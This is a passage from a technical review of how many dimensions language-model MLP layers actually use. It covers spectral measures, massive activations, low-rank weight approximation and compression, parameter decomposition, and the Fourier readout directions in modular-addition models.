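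Jha and Reagen fitted a power law to the trend, in which the count is proportional to the width raised to an exponent β. Doubling the width doubles the count if β is 1 and multiplies it by about 1.4 if β is 0.5.

| Nominal model size | β for participation ratio | β for soft rank |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.88 ± 0.49 |
| 130M | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 1.07 ± 0.29 |
| 250M | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.87 ± 0.35 |

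They conclude that extra width mainly adds weak directions, while the number of dominant ones soon levels off. The results for all three models lean that way, but the evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. The margins for the participation ratio's growth exponent include 1 in every model, so growth in proportion to width can't be ruled out for any single model. In two of them, the margins also include zero. In later experiments, *NerVE* even found that the participation ratio stayed a nearly constant share of the width when the normalisation layers were in their usual place.

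The shape of the spectrum is one reason to expect the participation ratio to grow slowly with width. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, the variance of the k-th component in models such as Llama falls roughly as 1/k^1.1 to 1/k^1.3. With an exponent of 1.2, the largest component would hold 23.4 percent of the variance in a layer of 768 neurons and 21.8 percent in a layer of 3,072. Because the largest components' shares barely change, the participation ratio would rise only from about 13 to 15 when the width quadruples. The top tenth of the components would hold 82 percent of the variance in the narrower layer and 87 percent in the wider one.

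Jha and Reagen suggest monitoring these counts to decide when to stop widening a layer. I would be cautious about that, because the model may use a weak direction strongly on a few tokens, just as it may use a neuron with a low average score. In the Llama experiment, the loss depended on nearly all the output directions, including very weak ones.

The follow-up, *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, suggests that the original result is less general. Jha and Reagen kept the architecture fixed and changed the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight updates. AdamW, a standard choice, scales the update for each weight separately. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every direction. In models with a nominal size of 160 million parameters, β for the participation ratio was 0.29 with AdamW and 0.82 with Muon. On rarer tokens,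 which make up about a third of the text, it was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. At 350 million parameters, β on these tokens was 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon.

Slower learning with AdamW doesn't explain the difference. When Jha and Reagen trained the AdamW models for twice as long, β fell from 0.29 to 0.03, meaning the participation ratio no longer grew consistently with width. These models had about the same perplexity as others trained with a third optimizer, Dion, for which β was 0.50. Models can therefore predict text about equally well while using their hidden dimensions differently.

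Some of the gap between optimizers could still come from the arbitrary scale of the neurons. These models use the square of ReLU, so doubling a neuron's input weights quadruples its activation, and dividing its output vector by four cancels the change. If AdamW produced more uneven neuron scales than Muon, its participation ratio would be lower even if the layers' outputs were equally varied. Measuring the outputs, or weighting each activation by the length of its output vector, would test this.

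### When a few huge activations dominate

One extreme value can dominate a spectrum, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and then one coordinate takes the value 8,000 on one token in a thousand. That coordinate's variance rises to about 64,000, or 98 percent of the total. The participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 1.03, although 999 of every 1,000 tokens vary as before. The effective rank falls only to about 410.

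Real models have values of this size. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the residual stream in a range of models and counted the components needed to reach fixed shares of the variance. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two components were enough for 50 to 90 percent of the variance. The largest values in Llama 3 8B were only 30 to 40, and models with similarly small values needed hundreds of components at every depth.

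The other directions still contained information. A linear classifier trained on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B identified the grammatical form of English words, such as plural or past tense, with 96 percent accuracy. Keeping only the top one or two components might have discarded most of that information.

These measurements cover the residual stream, so they don't show that the MLP layers' outputs or hidden activations are equally concentrated. A huge value that one layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the stream can look almost one-dimensional at layers whose own outputs are varied. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes these massive activations as extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, and finds that they produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers.

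Massive activations are fairly easy to find because they tend to occur in the same places. Earlier work summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) found them in fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and from then on points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

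Li and Subramani computed the largest absolute value, the highest mean absolute value and the highest standard deviation of any coordinate in each layer, which is a good first check. If one coordinate stands far above the rest, the analyst should look at which tokens are responsible and whether the top principal component lies almost entirely along that coordinate, then recompute the spectrum without those tokens. If the number of components needed for 90 percent of the variance jumps from one to several hundred, the apparent low rank came from a handful of tokens.

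A rule based on standard deviations, like the one in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, works well only when the extreme tokens are rare. They inflate the standard deviation themselves. If a share p of the vectors have the same huge length and the others are close to zero, the huge ones lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. For one token in 1,000 this is about 32, so a cut-off of five removes it easily. For one token in 20 it is only 4.4, and the rule removes nothing. A corpus of single sentences could easily contain that many first tokens, so it is safer to exclude the first token of each text by position.

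Massive activations are part of how the model works, and Sun and colleagues argue that they act much like extra parameters. An analyst should therefore report the dimension count with and without them, and say which tokens the second count excludes.

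## Measuring the rank of the weight matrices

An analyst can measure the rank of a layer's weight matrices without running the model on any text, so this test for low rank takes the least compute. The result is easy to misread, though, because the weights alone don't show which directions real inputs use.

### Singular values and stable rank

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

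$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,p_k\,q_k^{\top}$$

The p_k are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the q_k. When the matrix multiplies a vector x, each piece takes the component of x along p_k, multiplies it by the singular value σ_k, and adds that multiple of q_k to the output. In W_in, p_k is a direction in the residual stream and q_k is a pattern across the neurons. In W_out, these roles are reversed. A gated layer has two input matrices, W_gate and W_up, each with its own decomposition.

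By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, keeping the r pieces with the largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026), in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, give the formula for stable rank:

$$\mathrm{srank}(W)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

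A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101 but stable rank 2. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that the MLP matrices of the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J have stable ranks far below their dimensions. It links this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In a small network, stable ranks fell as the penalty rose, but the assumptions behind the paper's theory may not hold for large language models.

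### Comparison with a random matrix

A stable rank far below the dimension isn't necessarily a sign of learned structure, because random matrices have one too. If an m × d matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between

$$s(\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{d})\quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{d})$$

Suppose the entries of a large m × d random matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values then lie approximately between s(√m − √d) and s(√m + √d), and follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. For a random matrix the size of GPT-2's MLP matrices, with m = 3,072 and d = 768, these limits are 27.7s and 83.1s. The largest singular value is only three times the smallest, yet the stable rank is 341, or 44 percent of the maximum. For a square random matrix, the stable rank is 25 percent of the maximum.

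The stable rank also depends heavily on the single largest singular value. Tripling that value in the random matrix cuts the stable rank from 341 to 39, although the other 767 directions are unchanged and still account for 97 percent of the squared size.

Half the dimensions of a square random matrix capture about 89 percent of its variance. In *Exploring Extreme Parameter Compression for Pre-trained Language Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022) cut BERT's MLP matrices into square blocks and found that half the dimensions captured more than 90 percent of the variance in each block. They took this as a sign of redundancy, but the random baseline is nearly as high, so the result is weak evidence of low rank.

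*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 8B with the random curve. In Pythia's MLP matrices, some singular values were above the random range and others below it. The corresponding directions often lined up with principal components of the matrix's inputs, which suggests that training had shaped both the largest and smallest singular values. The alignment for the smallest values appeared late in training.

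They then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of a given type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. The size of a singular value is therefore an unreliable guide to how much its removal will raise perplexity.

### Directions that the output matrix ignores

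W_out must ignore most directions of hidden activity, whatever its singular values are. Suppose the hidden activations change from a to a + δ. The layer's output stays the same whenever

$$\delta\,W_{\text{out}}=0$$

The solutions form a space of dimension m minus the rank of W_out. Since W_out has d columns, its rank is at most d, so at least m − d directions have no effect on the output. When m = 4d, that is at least three-quarters of all directions. In GPT-2, it is at least 2,304 out of 3,072. In Llama 3.1 8B, where m = 3.5d, it is at least 10,240 out of 14,336, or 71 percent.

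This doesn't make three-quarters of the neurons redundant, because the directions that the output matrix maps to zero are combinations of neurons. For example, if three neurons have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), raising the first two activations by 1 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but changing only one activation changes it. Deleting a neuron usually moves the activations partly along other directions, which changes the output.

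The ignored directions do matter for the dimension counts of hidden activations. If a GPT-2 layer's activations varied equally in all 3,072 directions, at least three-quarters of that variance would never reach the residual stream. An analyst can remove this part by replacing a with

$$a\,W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{out}}^{+}$$

where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The layer's output stays exactly the same, and the spectrum of the new vectors includes only variation that affects it.

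### Weighting the decomposition by the data

If the inputs to a full-rank matrix vary in only a few directions, its outputs do too. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and on real text the first coordinate has a typical size of 0.1 and the second a typical size of 1. An ordinary rank-one approximation keeps the first direction because 3 is the larger singular value, but that direction contributes only 0.3² = 0.09 to the mean squared output, while the second contributes 1. The approximation therefore loses 92 percent of the mean squared output, even though it keeps 90 percent of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

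To avoid this, the analyst can minimise the error in the output instead of the error in the weights:

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(\widehat W)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert xW-x\widehat W\rVert^2$$

The solution, which *Lillama* describes for linear layers in general, comes from the principal components of the outputs. If the columns of Q_r are the top r components, computed without subtracting the mean, the best approximation is

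$$\widehat W=W\,Q_rQ_r^{\top}$$

In the example, it keeps the second direction and loses only 8 percent of the output.

Weighting by the data also explains why small singular values can matter, since they can still produce large outputs if the inputs are large along their directions. However, the measured rank then depends on the text. A direction that hardly matters on Wikipedia may be essential for mathematics, as was true of neurons in the pruning experiments on Qwen3-14B.

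### LASER: fewer directions, higher accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that cutting the rank of a matrix could improve a model. They replaced one MLP matrix in one layer with an ordinary low-rank approximation and did no further training. They called the method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. For each task, they chose the best combination of layer, matrix and rank on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest.

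| Accuracy | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (recall of facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Bios Gender (gender from a biography) | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |

The best results often came from extreme cuts in rank. On CounterFact, GPT-J did best when the input matrix of its last layer kept only 1 percent of its maximum rank. The gains came mostly from late layers, while cutting the rank of early MLP matrices did harm. Even in the late layers, the matrices' effective rank was far higher than the rank LASER kept, so the method discarded a substantial part of each matrix.

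Sharma and colleagues attributed the gains to removing noise. Before the cut, GPT-J often answered with a common word such as "the". When they kept only the components with small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggested that these conflicting answers combine into a generic word, and that removing the components that produce them uncovers facts the model has learned only weakly. Consistent with this, accuracy improved most on facts that were rare in GPT-J's training data.

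Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) offered a more specific explanation in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They argue that MLP layers tend to learn which words commonly follow others, while attention layers use information from the rest of the prompt. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to copy a token from earlier in the text, but replaced the correct token with a fixed noise token half the time. The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time. When they removed the second MLP layer, the model predicted the correct token with about 98 percent probability.

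A real model, Pythia 1B, showed the same shift. Given "Madrid is located in", it assigned a probability of 49.9 percent to "the" and 7.9 percent to "Spain". After LASER, it assigned 2.7 percent to "the" and 30.0 percent to "Spain".

This explanation also fits two findings by Sharma and colleagues. Removing the chosen layer sometimes worked better than keeping its matrix at full rank, though not as well as the low-rank version. Setting small weights to zero also produced similar gains on CounterFact. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the layer, whatever the method. "The" is also a reasonable continuation of "Madrid is located in", even though a factual test marks it wrong, so it makes sense that GPT-J's perplexity on text like its training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when LASER cut an input matrix.

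The best settings also vary between searches. *Compress to Impress* (2025), a follow-up, lists the settings found by two versions of a more efficient search. For predicting professions with GPT-J, one version kept 0.5 percent of the rank of an output matrix in layer 18, and the other kept 80 percent of the rank of an input matrix in layer 9. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one version made no reduction.

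The effect of removing small singular values may also depend on whether one does so before or after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's matrices and then fine-tuned the model on yes/no questions, its accuracy barely changed. When they fine-tuned the model first, the same removal sharply reduced accuracy. They suggest that this explains why LASER helped while other researchers found small singular values essential, and warn that removing them could undo alignment training. The experiment is only suggestive, because it did not test alignment and changed nearly every matrix in BERT at once, while LASER changed one matrix in a different model.

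### How far low-rank compression can go

Cutting the rank saves weights only if the cut is large enough. A matrix of rank r can be stored as two thin matrices with r(m + d) weights in total, so, as *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* notes, this saves space only when

$$r<\frac{md}{m+d}$$

Factoring an MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B into two smaller matrices saves weights only if it keeps at most about 3,185 directions, or 78 percent of the maximum rank of 4,096. Removing a fifth of the directions therefore saves nothing. Saving 40 percent of the weights means keeping only about 1,911 directions, or 47 percent.

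*Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy current models lose under low-rank compression without retraining. SVD-LLM, one of the methods compared, approximates each matrix separately and weights the error by the data. The paper's own method builds on one that approximates groups of matrices together. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 35 percent.

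| Model and method | Full model | 15% of weights removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVD-LLM | 74.0% | 57.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Odema and colleagues | 74.0% | 70.6% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, SVD-LLM | 71.9% | 63.1% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Odema and colleagues | 71.9% | 66.3% | 56.6% | 47.2% |

These figures cover compression of attention and MLP matrices together. But MLP matrices hold about 81 percent of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B's layers, so removing 30 or 40 percent of the weights means removing many from the MLP matrices. Accuracy drops moderately when the models lose 15 percent of their weights, but at 40 percent they lose about half or more of their advantage over guessing. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B's loss depends on nearly all the output directions of its middle MLP layer.

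Part of the damage comes from errors that build up across layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the squared error in the activations, as a fraction of their squared size, grew from about 0.01 at layer 5 to 0.27 at the last layer. Most methods compute each approximation from the original model's activations, which no longer match what the compressed layers receive. Odema and colleagues instead pass the calibration text through each compressed layer before compressing the next. This change, combined with adjusting how much they cut from each layer, improved accuracy by up to about 2.5 points over the method they built on. Better methods therefore help, but they haven't exposed a low-rank part that could replace the whole matrix.

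### Splitting a matrix into more pieces than its rank

A singular value decomposition has at most d pieces, all at right angles to each other, so it can't separate a larger number of overlapping computations. Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions. It expresses each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It looks for pieces that the model needs on only a few inputs.

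Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, or SPD, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g_c on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number m_c:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,p_c\,q_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

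The model has to produce nearly the same output when unimportant subcomponents shrink by any amount and essential ones stay intact. A penalty on g_c keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

Removing subcomponents at random can miss errors that cancel. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.16. But removing only the 500 that lower the logit raises it by 5.

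*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging permitted values of m_c. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage any one subcomponent from combining unrelated mechanisms.

### Live subcomponents and neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 GELU neurons per layer, or 12,288 in all. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. On average, the model used 205 of these per token.

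| Layer | Live subcomponents, attention and MLP | Used on an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Layer 1 has 848 live subcomponents, of which 386 belong to the attention matrices and 462 to the two MLP matrices, compared with 3,072 MLP neurons. The live subcomponents of either MLP matrix therefore span at most 462 of its 768 possible dimensions. Layer 1 is atypical because it has by far the fewest live subcomponents, but the whole model also has fewer live MLP subcomponents than neurons, which is relevant to how much superposition its MLP layers could contain.

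A subcomponent of W_in reads a single direction in the residual stream but can feed thousands of neurons, and a subcomponent of W_out can read a pattern across all of them. A low count of subcomponents therefore doesn't mean that the other neurons could be deleted. Some subcomponents also seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one for each sign of their input, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

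The number of active subcomponents doesn't seem to depend on how many the analyst allows. Bushnaq and colleagues varied that limit eightfold, and the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. These totals are all below the 9,972 they report for the main decomposition. In transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers, the number of live units grew roughly in line with the limit.

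It is less certain how much of the model the decomposition explains. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and using all the subcomponents raised this only to 2.72. Keeping just those with an importance above zero on each token raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. The 205 subcomponents per token therefore leave out a substantial part of what the model learned.

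The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches for long enough. After 20 steps, the outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats, but after 160 steps they diverged by 25 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8 nats. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because an adversary can make many tiny effects that normally cancel add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require.

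The number of subcomponents needed for a prediction can depend heavily on the test. When the model had to close an angle bracket, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket if the others were switched off. The same 14 failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of each of the others to leave on.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with the direction that promotes the token "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

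They compared the manual edit with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank change to a matrix from examples. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text.

The edit is good evidence that the chosen subcomponent helps predict emoticons, because a single change to its output had the intended effect. It is much weaker evidence that VPD has found the right subcomponents throughout the model, because Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately chose a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents, and most behaviours may be harder to isolate.

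## Fitting neurons and finding the readout directions of a task

Llama 3.1 8B needs nearly all the output directions of its middle MLP layer to predict general text, but a single task may depend on only a few of them. To find those few, an analyst has to trace the layer's output to the later computation that uses it. This is easiest when the unembedding uses the output directly, because the path from neurons to logits is then a matrix multiplication.

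### The neuron-to-logit map

Multiplying the layer's output matrix by the unembedding W_U gives the neuron-to-logit map:

$$W_L = W_{\text{out}}\,W_U$$

Row i of W_L lists how much each token's logit changes when the activation of neuron i rises by 1. If the row vector a holds the layer's activations on a token, the layer directly adds aW_L plus a constant from the bias to the logits.

For a task with a fixed set of answers, the analyst keeps only the columns for those answers and subtracts the mean of each row, since raising every answer's logit equally doesn't change which one is highest. A singular value decomposition then splits the layer's contribution into separate pieces:

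$$aW_L=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(a\cdot p_k)\,q_k^{\top}$$

Each p_k is a readout direction in the layer's activations, and q_k is the pattern of logits that it controls. The analyst can then compare how much of the activations' variance and how much of the logits' variance each direction carries:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a\cdot p_k)}{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(a_i)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a\cdot p_k)}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a\cdot p_j)}$$

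These shares can differ greatly. Suppose the activations vary along two readout directions, with variances of 1 and 50 and singular values of 10 and 1. The first direction accounts for only 2 percent of the activations' variance, so principal component analysis of the activations would rank it last, but it accounts for 67 percent (100/150) of the logits' variance.

The map covers only the direct path to the logits, so it misses the effects of later layers and of the normalisation that most models apply just before the unembedding. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B that write mostly in directions the unembedding maps almost to zero. Their rows in the map are therefore close to zero, but they make the residual stream vector longer, and the normalisation divides by its length. If such a neuron doubles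 the length, it halves every logit, which makes the model less confident without changing its top choice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of the predictions disproportionately more than the loss.

### Ten readout directions for addition modulo 113

The best-known worked example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the correct answer for 100 and 20 is 7. The model has one attention layer, one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and no normalisation. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorised them, and much later began to answer the other pairs correctly.

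The neuron-to-logit map describes this model almost completely, because no layer follows the MLP and removing what bypasses it leaves accuracy unchanged. The map has 113 columns, one for each answer, so its rank could be as high as 113. Instead of a singular value decomposition, Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform over the answers, which writes each neuron's row as a sum of waves. They found that five frequencies were enough:

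$$W_L\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\big(u_k\,C_k^{\top}+v_k\,S_k^{\top}\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here C_k lists cos(w_k c) for every answer c, and S_k lists sin(w_k c). The ten vectors u_k and v_k are the readout directions. The residual of this approximation has less than 0.55 percent of the norm of W_L.

The next step is to see what the activations look like along these directions. Call the two input numbers x and y. The projection onto u_k is close to a multiple of cos(w_k(x + y)), and the projection onto v_k is close to the same multiple of sin(w_k(x + y)). These single waves explain between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance along each of the ten directions. The map multiplies them by the waves for the answers, and a standard identity combines the two products:

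$$\cos(w_k(x+y))\cos(w_kc)+\sin(w_k(x+y))\sin(w_kc)=\cos(w_k(x+y-c))$$

This cosine is largest when c is the correct sum. A weighted sum of five such cosines explains 95 percent of the variance of the logits.

The model needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one.

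Nanda and colleagues also fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of x and y at a single key frequency. The polynomial explained more than 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 percent). These 433 neurons fall into clusters by frequency, and each cluster writes only to the two directions for its own frequency. The cluster for frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

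They then tested whether the model could do without everything the fits left out:

| Change to the MLP layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in x + y from those fits | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Project the activations onto the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the model does worse than chance without the ten directions. The improvements in the middle of the table matter less than they seem, since the original model already gives the correct answer a probability of over 99.9999 percent. The replacement test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show that the model can work without them.

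Four more models, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies and therefore six or eight readout directions. The frequencies differed from model to model. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which would keep the number of readout directions small even for large moduli.

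The quality of the fit can vary with the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined networks that learned addition modulo 31 under different learning rules. Waves in x + y − c explained 90 percent of the variance of the logits under one rule, but only 57 and 42 percent under two others.

### Why many neurons feed two directions

If 44 neurons write to only two directions, it's tempting to conclude that 42 of them are redundant. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, show why this doesn't follow. They studied a similar transformer with fixed attention, which adds numbers modulo 59 and also has 512 neurons. Write k for a key frequency already multiplied by 2π/59. A neuron i in that frequency's cluster receives an input proportional to

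$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(x-y)\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(x+y)+\phi_i\big)$$

where φ_i is the neuron's phase. Its effect on the logit of answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ_i), with exactly double the phase. Expanding this cosine explains the low rank:

$$\cos(kc+2\phi_i)=\cos(2\phi_i)\cos(kc)-\sin(2\phi_i)\sin(kc)$$

Every neuron in the cluster therefore writes a mixture of the same two patterns, cos(kc) and sin(kc), so the cluster's part of the map has rank 2 whether there are three neurons or three hundred.

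The number of neurons affects how accurately the cluster computes what it writes. The factor that contains x − y is the same for all of them, so set it aside for the moment. What remains is a weighted sum, over the neurons' phases, of ReLU(cos(k(x + y)/2 + φ_i))·cos(kc + 2φ_i). If the phases are spread around the circle, this sum approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the height of one thin rectangle under the curve:

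$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(x+y)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(x+y-c))$$

Substituting θ = φ + k(x + y)/2 shows why. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), where D = k(x + y − c), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ. The remaining term is cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3, so the result is the same cosine that peaks at the correct answer.

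With too few neurons, the sum also contains unwanted waves, which can raise the logits of wrong answers. For N evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, where N is even and at least 6, the largest unwanted wave has a relative size of

$$\frac{3}{(N-2)^2-1}$$

This is 20 percent of the signal for 6 neurons, 3 percent for 12 and 0.6 percent for 24.

In the trained model, the error was between 3 and 5 percent, depending on the frequency. For the frequency with an error of 5 percent, the average gap between phases was 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. With perfect spacing, their error would be far below 0.1 percent, while random phases with equal weights would typically give about 25 percent, so training spaced the neurons well but not perfectly. A dozen perfectly spaced neurons would be about as accurate as the 116, so the cluster has spare neurons, but a sum over only two would be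 badly wrong.

Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove upper limits on the error without trying every input. The limits, 48 to 70 percent, are much looser than the measured errors, but an explanation that captured nothing could not have given a limit below 100 percent. They repeated the analysis on 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and 82 percent of the clusters in those models had errors below 10 percent.

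Replacing ReLU with a square makes the cancellation easier to see. According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a neuron with frequency w and phase φ then contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos(w(x+y-c))+2\cos(wc+2\phi)+\cos(w(x+y+c)+4\phi)$$

multiplied by a factor that depends only on x − y. The first term is the signal and is the same for every phase, while the other two are noise. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° cancel the noise exactly. ReLU needs more neurons because it produces more unwanted waves.

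If this account is right, the z/2 part of ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 should cancel across neurons. He and colleagues tested this by taking a network trained with ReLU on addition modulo 23 and swapping the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |z| or z², but fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing, with z or z³.

### Addition in language models

Language models also use waves to add, though the fits are less complete. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the residual stream vector for a number n as a linear combination of nine functions: n itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πn/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a helix.

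In GPT-J, the outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for the sum x + y. These layers affect the logits mostly through later layers, so the neuron-to-logit map would largely miss their effect. Layers 19 to 27 then read the helix and write more directly to the logits.

They also fitted the neurons' inputs in GPT-J, before the nonlinearity, with lines and waves in x, y and x + y:

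$$N(x,y)=\sum_{t\in\{x,\,y,\,x+y\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\Big)\Big]$$

This formula has 27 coefficients per neuron. With all but 4,587 neurons (about 1 percent of the total) held at their averages, the model still solved 80 percent of the problems. Replacing the inputs of these 4,587 neurons with the fits kept roughly 75 percent of that performance. In the modular-addition transformer, by contrast, replacing neurons with their fits had no effect on accuracy.

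GPT-J's mistakes support this account. More than 70 percent of the wrong numbers it gave were exactly 10 too high or too low, as one would expect if waves with a period of 10 strongly influence the logits.

The helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected was because its MLP layers are gated. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) traced Llama's addition to the MLP of layer 18. They first used optimisation to find a subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer, so that replacing its contents with those from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. The subspace for addition had 16 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the residual stream. Interventions on a subspace found this way can mislead, so the evidence from the neurons is important.

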